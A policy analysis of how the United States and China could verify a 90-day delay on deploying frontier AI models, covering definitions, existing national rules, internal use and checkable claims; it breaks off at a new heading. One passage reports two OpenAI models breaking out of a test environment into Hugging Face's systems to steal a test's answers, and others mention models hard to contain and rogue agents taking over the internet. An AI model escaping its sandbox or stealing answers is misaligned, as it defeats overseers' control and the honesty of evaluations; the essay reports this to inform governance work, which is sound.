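# Verifying international commitments to delay deployment of frontier AI models

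## What a deployment delay is and why rivals would need to check it

A deployment delay, or waiting period, is an agreed minimum time between a defined starting event, such as the registration of a new AI model, and the first day its owner may use it. The delay would apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American and Chinese companies make the most powerful ones, and each government worries both about what such models might do and about what the other might do with a better one. Suppose the two states agreed to wait 90 days after registering each new frontier model before using it. Each would want to know whether the other had waited. Watching for product launches would not be enough, because a company or ministry can use a model for months without releasing it, and people with access to its files can copy them in secret.

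No international agreement to delay deployment exists, though in 2026 the United States and China held official talks on AI risk, and the heads of the largest AI companies called for a slower pace.

### From training to release

A developer makes a frontier model by running a training program on thousands of specialised chips, usually for weeks or months. The program adjusts the weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. During the run, the developer saves copies of the current weights, called checkpoints, so that a hardware failure does not ruin the run and staff can measure progress. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, use tools and work through long problems. Staff and outside evaluators then test it for useful and dangerous abilities. After that, the developer may begin internal deployment,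 using the unreleased model for real work such as writing the company's own software. The last step, if the developer takes it, is external release to customers, partners or the public.

In practice, training and deployment can overlap. A checkpoint from the middle of a run can already write useful code, and developers often keep training a model that customers are using. A waiting period therefore needs a defined starting event and clear prohibitions. Under the example rule, the developer registers the model once training is complete. For the next 90 days, the developer may test the model, but neither the developer nor its government may use it for real work or give it to anyone else. A weaker rule would delay only external release.

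Developers continue training the next model during a deployment delay, unlike in a pause, a stronger measure in which they stop training more capable models. The American company Anthropic proposed a mechanism for a pause in June 2026, which an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes as a joint suspension by leading laboratories in several countries, conditional on effective verification. Another stronger measure, a cap on computing power, allows training but limits its scale. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict both the scale of training and dangerous research while preserving access to current, safe applications.

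A deployment delay restricts developers much less than a limit on training would. They may improve their models as fast as they can, but must wait a fixed time before deploying each one. Progress would slow only to the extent that developers need each new model to build the next. That dependence is no longer small. Anthropic disclosed in June that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of its internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A delay is in one respect harder to check than a limit on training. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, whereas a model being tested and a model in use can run on the same chips in much the same way.

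### What waiting buys, and what waiting alone costs

The most obvious use of a delay is testing, since some faults appear only after a model gets more autonomy or capability. Software makers can also use the time to fix security flaws the model finds before attackers have anything as good. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit flaws that had sat in widely used software for nearly two decades. Banks, hospitals and power companies can prepare as well; OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has spoken of giving society "enough time" to "harden" around new levels of capability. A state that learns of a rival's new model 90 days before its use can ask questions and adjust its defences, and is less likely to be taken by surprise.

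Delaying a model's deployment does not make testing it safe. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. One of the two was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). A delay on external release would not have covered that prototype, and neither would a delay on all use that exempted testing.

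How much a state loses by waiting depends on who else waits. Suppose State A registers a model on 1 March and State B registers an equally good one on 1 June. With no rule, A can use its model three months before B. If both observe the 90-day delay, A may start on 30 May and B on 30 August, so A keeps its three-month lead. If only A waits, its lead shrinks to two days, because A starts on 30 May and B on 1 June.

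Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone does better if all hold back, but each does better still by going ahead while the others wait. In a single round, cheating is the better choice whatever the other side does. A rule that covers every new model creates many rounds, and a state that cheats on one model risks losing its rival's restraint on all later ones. Let *g* be what a state gains by using a model early, *L* what it loses if its rival finds out and stops waiting too, and *p* the chance of discovery. A state that considers only expected gains and losses will keep the rule only if *p* × *L* is greater than *g*. If the loss is four times the gain, the chance of discovery must be above one in four. This calculation is crude and assumes the rival discovers the cheating early enough to respond, but it shows that an agreement without checks is weak,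 because as *p* approaches zero, no loss of future cooperation is large enough to deter cheating.

### Who checks whom

Verification means checking whether a state is keeping its promise. The state being checked is the prover, and the state or international body that checks it is the verifier. Under the example rule, each state would be both. Some checks need the prover's cooperation, such as inspections or devices that record what its computers are doing. Others rely on national technical means, which are a state's own tools for remote monitoring, such as satellites and seismic stations. These need no access to the prover's territory.

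Remote methods can only partly verify an AI agreement. An article in War on the Rocks notes that data centres and their power sources are visible, and that an agreement could require owners to provide logs of how they have used them. A satellite image alone does not show which model is running inside a data centre. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper by American, European, Chinese and other researchers, divides the possible methods into those based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. It says that some are more mature than others and that they need further research and testing.

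### The politics in 2026

The public push for such tools came from inside the industry. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the signatory list on the code-sharing site GitHub has 1,134 entries, some anonymous, for that first day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). By 4 August the number had passed 1,300, according to a congressman's statement of support (Gottheimer, 2026, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind.

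The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) notes that they also did not specify how development should be slowed. A deployment delay is one of several possible methods, so someone could support the statement without supporting a 90-day wait.

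The tone was sharper six weeks later, when Amodei called for an immediate slowdown in an essay of 12 September. He warned that a swarm of rogue AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Altman and Elon Musk agreed the same day. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

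The governments moved more cautiously. Their dialogue on AI grew out of the May summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Beijing. China announced it as a formal outcome, while Washington at first issued no parallel statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security, but he kept export controls on chips out of the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). After the Washington summit later that week, both sides said they would set up a channel for AI incidents and scheduled an AI dialogue for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes Trump as intending to leave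 AI regulation "exactly where it is".

Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was the agenda item closest to a deployment delay, since a waiting period is largely time for such tests, but sharing methods does not commit either side to hold a model back. Two days before Xi and Trump met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

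Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that at Shenzhen on 19 November Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for human control of AI. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

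As of early December 2026, there is no binding international deployment delay. The United States and China have an agreement to set up an alert channel, a continuing dialogue and, by Bessent's account, an understanding about military decisions. None of these obliges either state to keep a finished model out of use. In the summer, the US government had Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI postpone the full release of another, but those were national decisions that it could reverse without consulting China.

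### Whether to seek one

The argument for a joint delay starts from self-interest. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that the American and Chinese governments need only understand the danger of losing control of AI, and don't need to trust each other. It thinks Beijing probably fears an uncontrollable model from an American laboratory under commercial pressure more than one from its own companies. If so, China has a reason to want American models held back for testing, and might accept the same rule at home. In September the state broadcaster China Central Television set out what observers took to be Beijing's conditions for talks: a distinction between genuine security threats and mere technological competition, and proof that any rules would bind American companies too, with third-party audits. Both sound like terms for a bargain, but a broadcaster's post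 is weak evidence of what a government would sign.

Carnegie Endowment (2026) favours a more modest course, in which both countries work on safety and share their testing methods. It notes that China already requires models to be registered and tested, and that this has not dramatically slowed innovation there. A delay that starts with registration would thus be partly familiar to Chinese companies.

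Opponents of a slowdown think it would help the rival. "We can't pause," Bessent said on 8 September, because "the Chinese won't pause." Some advocates of a slowdown also fear a Chinese lead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, calls it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of China, and Amodei wrote in his September essay that a Chinese lead would pose grave danger to the world. There is also financial pressure against slowing down, since companies tied to expectations about AI make up about 40% of the US stock market's value, according to Axios.

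This objection is sound against waiting alone, as the dates above show. It is much weaker against a joint delay, because equal waits leave the leader's margin unchanged. China, however, may object to preserving that margin. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. A fixed wait for every model would not forbid China from catching up, but it would not help China do so either. The dispute over American chip exports was also still unresolved after the Shenzhen meeting, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

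Others doubt that any promise between the United States and China would hold. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of copying American models by training on their output, a charge that Beijing called groundless. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University replies that an alert system requires only an admission of shared vulnerability, not prior strategic trust. That is reasonable for an alert system, where each government decides what to report. A deployment delay demands more, because each state would have to show its rival, for every delayed model, that it was not using a valuable system held in its own laboratories.

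## What the agreement would have to define

Under the example rule, a new frontier model may not be used until 90 days after it is registered. An inspector could not check compliance with the rule as written, because it doesn't specify which models count, what exactly starts the 90 days, what "use" means or what the owner may do with the model in the meantime. The evidence a verifier needs depends on how negotiators settle these points.

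### Existing rules as drafts

Several governments have written rules about access to models before release. These rules are the closest thing to draft treaty language, but none requires a fixed waiting period.

In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian body in the US Commerce Department, agreed with developers to evaluate models before and after public release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave the security agencies a larger role. It told officials to design a voluntary framework through which a developer could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". An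 earlier draft specified 90 days. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that Trump put off signing that draft after people in industry objected, including the venture capitalist David Sacks. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) describes the final version as a lighter federal touch.

The order's 30 days are a maximum period for government access, whereas a deployment delay needs a minimum. A developer could hand over a model on Monday and release it on Friday. It could also skip the review, because the order rules out mandatory licensing or clearance. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies that do not take part face no penalty but may be less likely to win government contracts. The Center for American Progress calls the programme voluntary in name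 only, because the administration had used export controls in June to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models out of public access. Whether or not the programme is voluntary in practice, American law does not require a delay, so a foreign government could not hold Washington to one.

Officials finished the framework in early August and kept it private. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes its terms based on press reports and people familiar with the briefing. The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, though officials had not clearly defined either phrase. They reportedly asked companies for models as close to launch-ready as possible, rather than early checkpoints. The framework appears to exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download. During the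 review, models stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and Axios reports that "employees would be limited from accessing models". If that is right, the framework restricts internal deployment, which most earlier proposals ignored.

On 29 September senators blocked a bill that provided for 45 days of government access. The same day Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control. A developer should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent outside auditor, and have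 a committee of independent directors oversee all of this.

The voluntary White House AI safety accord sets no waiting period and creates no regulatory duty, though Trump called it morally binding. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that some of its practices were already in place at the six companies. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. An outside auditor could help verify a future delay, since the auditor would see a company's controls before release, but the accord sets no start or end date for the auditor to check.

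Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The Act sets no waiting period between notification and release. It exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and its recitals largely leave out models that a company uses only for internal processes.

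China's Interim Measures of 2023 require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for public generative AI services that could shape opinion or mobilise people. In practice companies complete the filing before launch, however long it takes. The Measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. A European notification can arrive while a model is still in training and a Chinese filing shortly before launch, but a company in either place can use an unreleased model internally while facing few requirements. Both systems also depend heavily on developers' self-reporting, which the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says is no substitute for outside verification.

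### Which models count

The easiest threshold for an outsider to check is an amount of computing, which is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip and the running time. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, but achieve 40% of that in practice, together perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and pass the European threshold in about 29 days. A verifier who knows how many chips a site has and how long they ran can, without seeing the model, calculate the most computing the site could have used for training. Scher and colleagues also define the training limits in their proposed agreement as amounts of computing.

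The amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to its ability, however. Better methods can produce the same ability with fewer operations, and a developer can train a small model on the output of a large one, as the US government accuses six Chinese firms of doing. A treaty that relied on a fixed computing threshold would miss a growing number of dangerous models each year.

The June order selects models by what they can do. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects American ones, runs benchmarks that Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes as classified. Its director then decides which models are covered. This approach could cover a small model that is very good at breaking into computers. But the benchmarks test only cyber capabilities, so the order could miss a model that is dangerous in biology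 but mediocre at hacking. A rival also could not check the NSA's decisions, because it would know neither the tests nor the threshold.

The agreement could also define ability relative to other models. The Center for American Progress describes covered models as ones that "match or exceed" the most advanced models of the day. That definition stays current as models improve, but it would apply mostly to whichever state was ahead. A state whose best model was slightly behind its rival's might never have to delay deployment.

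The agreement could instead use a whitelist of approved systems. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests that AI systems should need approval before deployment, "including internal-only deployment", perhaps by passing a standard set of evaluations. The prover then has to show that everything running in a data centre is on the list. The verifier only has to detect that something unlisted is running, without identifying it as a secret model. This wording is the strongest for verification, but it would be far too burdensome if it covered every simple system, such as spam filters. Negotiators could combine the approaches by using a computing threshold to exclude small models, an agreed test to bring dangerous ones back in, and a list of models that have completed the required delay.

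The agreement would need a separate clause for open weights. Nolan notes that the American framework omits them, and so excludes the models that worry Washington most, those released by China's Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The same gap would be worse in a joint agreement, because a developer could avoid the wait by publishing its weights, and nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. If the agreement covered open weights, a breach would be easy to see but still impossible to undo. The clause would also burden Chinese companies more than American ones, since the best open models are Chinese.

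The agreement would also have to define when an update makes a new model. If every change did, a developer that updated its model weekly would restart the 90 days each week and never release anything, but if no change did, it could release an entirely new model under an old name. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines address a related problem. Under them, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. A treaty could use a similar threshold, but it would have to add up all changes since the last registered version. Otherwise a developer could make four updates of 30% each, 120% in total, without crossing the threshold.

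### What starts the clock

Starting the waiting period when a training run crosses a computing threshold gives early warning, but much of the period can pass before training ends. For example, if a run crosses the threshold on 1 March and ends on 15 May, a 90-day wait would end on 30 May, leaving only 15 days to test the finished model.

Counting the delay from the end of training avoids this, if the parties can agree on when training ends. Developers often follow the main run with months of further training in which the model learns to use tools or solve long problems. A company could declare the model finished after the main run and call the rest "refinement". A verifier would need records of the whole process to challenge that claim.

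The American approach counts back from a planned release. This is convenient for companies, and a launch-ready model is much closer than an early checkpoint to what customers will get. But the developer may already have used the model internally for months. A model that the developer never intends to release, such as OpenAI's prototype in the Hugging Face break-in, has no release date to count back from, so the countdown never starts.

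Registration gives both states a date that neither can dispute later. The developer has a reason to register early, since its waiting period then ends sooner. It might register a half-trained model on 1 March, keep training it, and on 30 May release something much stronger under the same entry. To prevent this, the entry has to refer to one exact version of the weights, which a digital fingerprint can identify. A company that wants to use a model secretly has a reason never to register it, so the agreement also needs a deadline for registering, such as before the first use other than testing.

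Tying the 90-day wait to one registered copy also settles most of the problem of continued training. The registered copy stays unchanged. The developer may train another copy further, but must register that copy separately and wait another 90 days before deploying it. A company that registered a new copy every month could deploy one every month, always about three months behind its newest. If testers found a fault, the corrected copy would have to wait again, unless the parties agreed on a short list of safety repairs that did not restart the 90 days. Developers would press for a long list, and some safety repairs would also make the model more useful.

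### What counts as deployment

The narrowest definition of deployment covers only release to the public. A verifier could check for that by opening an account, but the agreement would still let a company sell the model privately to a hundred banks. A wider definition covers access by anyone outside the developer and its government. The verifier would then have to look at contracts, user accounts and network traffic, or hear from a customer.

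The wider definition would forbid early access for trusted partners, so defenders could not run the new model on real software to find the flaws they are supposed to repair during the wait. The White House order provides for such partners so that they can secure critical infrastructure, and its related measures mention rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. An exception for named defenders would restore the benefit, but attackers could exploit the same flaws that defenders report for repair. The list of partners would therefore have to be short and known to both states, and the partners would have to report what they find to whoever maintains the software.

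A still wider definition includes internal deployment, where the advantages of secret use are greatest. Under this definition, whether running a model counts as deployment depends on the purpose, which the chips' activity does little to reveal. Training makes the distinction harder to draw. A developer may have a model attempt thousands of programming tasks and adjust its weights according to the results, and the staff could keep the programs. The developer might also have the delayed model write exercises for training its successor. An agreement intended to stop the model from doing real work would have to name such cases and, to be consistent, count writing exercises as use.

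Military and intelligence use is the hardest of these to define. Exempting it would weaken the checks everywhere else. If a verifier found a delayed model running in a commercial data centre, the owner could say it was working for the army. Negotiators may still want an exemption, because neither side will happily open its military computers to inspection. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, which proposes a whitelist, recognises that rules without military exemptions would need particularly robust checks. An exemption would at least have to be limited to particular sites and amounts of computing, and even then a state could get most of what it wanted by moving the model to those sites.

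### When a review looks like use

Testing is an obvious activity to permit during the delay, but it matters who does it. Suppose the NSA receives an unreleased model for 30 days to test how well the model can break into computers. A realistic test would have the model look for flaws in software that people actually use. The agency would then have a measure of the model's ability and perhaps a collection of previously unknown flaws, which it could report to the software's makers or keep for spying. The Chinese government would have no way to tell which the agency had done.

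The order would not reassure Beijing much. Apart from the review, it directs officials to make covered models available to government agencies where appropriate, for cyber defence. It sets confidentiality, use and nondisclosure conditions on the government's access, but these protect the developer and its intellectual property and give other countries no assurances. China could see the 30-day review as a period when American intelligence had the model and nobody else did. Americans would presumably have the same concern if China's Ministry of State Security tested a new Chinese model.

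Giving the job to a civilian body such as CAISI would help somewhat. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the proposed FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to handle oversight for domestic reasons, so that people can see and question it. But civilian testers can still pass their findings to spies. The arrangement would be more convincing if both states agreed on the tests in advance, ran them on software built for the purpose and limited who could see the full output. Under the August framework, Nolan reports, a mix of officials will run the review rather than a single agency. That makes it harder for an outsider to establish who had access.

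### From a goal to a checkable claim

Shih and colleagues examine how the goals of AI governance can become "concrete, checkable claims". The example rule shows why this step is necessary. Its goal is to give both societies time to prepare for a new model. The obligation that follows, "do not use it for 90 days", is a statement about every computer in a country, and no amount of evidence from one building can prove it. To get something that an inspector can test, the parties have to tie it to a particular file, to places, to dates and to quantities. For a model registered on 1 March, the prover might make four claims:

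1. The registered file contains the complete weights of the new model.
2. From 1 March until 30 May, those weights ran only at one listed site, on the agreed tests, for at most 200,000 chip-hours.
3. Every other large model running in the declared data centres has completed its wait.
4. The state has no undeclared data centre that could run the new model.

The limit in the second claim replaces a judgement about purpose with a number. A site with 500 chips could supply 1,080,000 chip-hours in 90 days, so a cap of 200,000 would leave it idle more than four-fifths of the time. The operator could still pass off some real work as testing, but the parties would know roughly how much was possible. They would have to set the cap carefully, because thorough testing of a capable model also takes a lot of computing.

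Checking claims of this kind need not expose the model. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) favours a narrow set of claims that outsiders can check while weights and data stay private. On the Chinese side, Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* describes tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and cryptography that can prove an event took place without revealing the weights. Such a record would support the second claim for the listed site, but it could not show that a copy of the weights was idle somewhere else.

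The order of the claims matters too. In a critique of OpenAI's proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that duties such as outside audits depend on earlier steps that the proposal never spells out. Similarly, a log that names the registered model is of little use until someone has established what the registered file contains. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford-led report, finds that, even under pessimistic technical and political assumptions, states could verify rules on AI development and deployment in data centres within a few years, given serious effort. That finding applies most naturally to the second and third claims, whereas the fourth requires a search of a whole country.

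### Three versions of the example rule

In each version below, a 90-day delay starts when the developer registers one exact copy of a finished frontier model. Each version binds companies and governments, including armed forces and intelligence agencies, and counts publishing the weights as a release.

**Version A bans external release.** The developer may not give customers, partners or the public access to the model or its weights. The developer and its own government may use it as they like. The prover only has to show that nobody else has access.

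**Version B: no internal deployment either.** The developer and its government may test the model and train further copies, but may not use it for real work. This is the example rule as first described. The prover has to show what the model was doing whenever it ran, so the parties must agree on what counts as testing and what counts as work.

**Version C: weights sealed except for agreed tests.** The weights stay under seal in listed storage, and the model runs only at a listed site, on tests that both states have accepted. The seal must also cover late checkpoints, because a copy from the day before training ended would be almost as capable as the final model. Version C restricts the owner most, but the verifier doesn't have to judge why the model was run, because running it anywhere else for any reason breaks the rule.

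| During the 90 days | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release, including open weights | No | No | No |
| Early access for trusted partners | No | No | No |
| Real work by the developer's staff | Yes | No | No |
| Military or intelligence operations | Yes, by the developer's own government | No | No |
| Further training from the registered weights | Yes, but the result needs its own wait | Yes, but the result needs its own wait | No |
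| Training of other models | Yes | Yes, without help from the delayed model | Yes, without help from the delayed model |
| Testing | Yes | Yes | Agreed tests at the listed site only |

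## Why use inside a company or government is the hard case

Version A is the easiest of the example rule's three versions to check, because a developer that releases a model wants people to know about it. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, illustrates how much outsiders can work out from public sources. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the European Union and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States. Europeans got the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus 71 days after Americans did, a gap about as long as the example rule's wait, although software developers in Europe got access at the same time as Americans.

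A verifier could therefore check most of Version A with a user account and news reports. The two dates needed are those of registration and launch. The Claude case shows that the parties would have to define which form of access counts as a release. GovAI's researchers were less sure why companies had delayed, and only tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases they found to regulation. That uncertainty would not affect verification of Version A, which depends on dates rather than reasons.

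Releases to a few customers are harder to detect. In the first five months of 2026, companies gave several models, including Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5 Cyber, only to selected organisations. GovAI's researchers could count these programmes because they were public knowledge. A company that meant to break Version A would sell secretly to buyers who also had reasons to keep the sale secret. But each new customer is another organisation that might reveal the breach, so the company could hide only a small breach for long.

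GovAI measures every delay from a model's American release, not from the end of training, a date that outsiders seldom learn. The dataset therefore doesn't show how long the companies had been using the models themselves before release.

### What Version A leaves open

Under Version A, the developer and its own government may use the model throughout the wait. Suppose a company finishes a better model every 30 days and registers each one immediately. It would always have three models newer than anything the public can use with a 90-day wait, and six with a 180-day wait. A longer wait gives hospitals and banks more time to prepare for each model, but it also puts the company and its government further ahead of everyone else. A rival state studying the public models would then learn less about the models that the company and its government have.

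A developer could also comply with Version A indefinitely by never releasing the model. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. A rival government could not do much with the phrase "far more powerful", because it is not a measurement. Axios also reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and that staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Few existing rules would apply to such a model, apart from the American review framework, which reportedly limits staff access.

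### What early internal use is worth

The best public evidence on the value of internal use comes from AI companies that use their own models for research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measures how much its coding agents contribute. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company estimated that in October agents working without human intervention completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The agents were much better at some jobs than others. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they failed 75% of complex tasks in writing inference code, the software that runs finished models.

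OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users up to $23,000. Emberson documents the recent growth in this use in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Spending is weak evidence of value because the company pays itself, but researchers seem to think the agents are worth a lot. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents.

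There are reasons to discount these numbers. The mix of tasks changed between March and October, so the numbers may partly reflect researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. An earlier OpenAI report, from September, left uncertain outcomes out of its success charts, and more than half of its successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention, as The Rundown AI points out. Researchers complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor judgement. But they also said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key ideas for training GPT-6.2 Astra, so the company's AI was already helping to design its successors.

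The more serious difficulty for a deployment delay is that the figures describe all of OpenAI's agents together. A company that obeyed Version B could keep using its older models, so it would lose only what the newest one adds. Success on the two-to-four-hour tasks rose by 23 percentage points in seven months, or about 10 points every 90 days. Roughly, then, if OpenAI had been limited to agents 90 days older, it might have completed 36% of those tasks in October instead of 46%. Anthropic's measure, which relies partly on Claude's own ratings, gives a similar result. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, which is about 12 points per 90 days. A loss of this size would only inconvenience a laboratory, though it would grow if each new model improved on the last by more.

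METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines the effect on a whole company. METR is a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), it is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free access to models. Its researchers spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data on released and unreleased models, computing, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, 90 days of development brings as much progress as 171 days used to.

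It is less certain how much of this comes from AI. METR tentatively estimates about 80%. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. METR had no controlled experiment comparing teams with and without the newest models.

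Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up individual researchers by much more. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The argument starts from the two sources of progress, more computing for training and better methods. If the growth in computing has not changed, methods must be improving two to three times as fast for the total to double. Better methods in turn need both researchers' labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate at which methods improve is proportional to

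√(labour × experimental computing)

and with computing held fixed, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra then raises the estimate to about ten, because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve from internal models. The agreement is striking, but Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the doubling rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of chips would cancel the benefit of extra labour. A shortage could still limit progress later.

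METR's work also shows how little an outsider can learn about internal use, even with the company's help. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. In August the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the company exceeded two overall. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early-warning threshold by then. A Chinese inspector would start with the public version, and Anthropic's reason for redacting would apply more strongly to a rival state than to a nonprofit.

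### Ninety days against the American lead

Whether a 90-day head start matters between states depends on how close they are. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts American models about seven months, or roughly 210 days, ahead of China's. If the United States secretly used its models at once while China waited the 90 days required by the example rule, the American lead in actual use would grow to about 300 days. If China cheated and the United States waited, the lead would shrink to about 120 days, and China would still be behind.

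If the leader were only two months ahead, a follower that cheated would end up 30 days ahead. A longer wait would also help a cheater. Under a 180-day rule, China would cut a seven-month lead to one month by cheating. States would therefore need the strictest checks when they were nearly level or had agreed to a long wait.

Estimates of the American lead also cover only the models that outsiders can test. If American companies hold much stronger models in reserve, the real gap is wider than the estimated seven months, and if Chinese companies do, it is narrower. A government deciding whether to cheat, or whether to suspect cheating, would not know whether the gap is wider or narrower than estimated.

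### How many chips a secret copy needs

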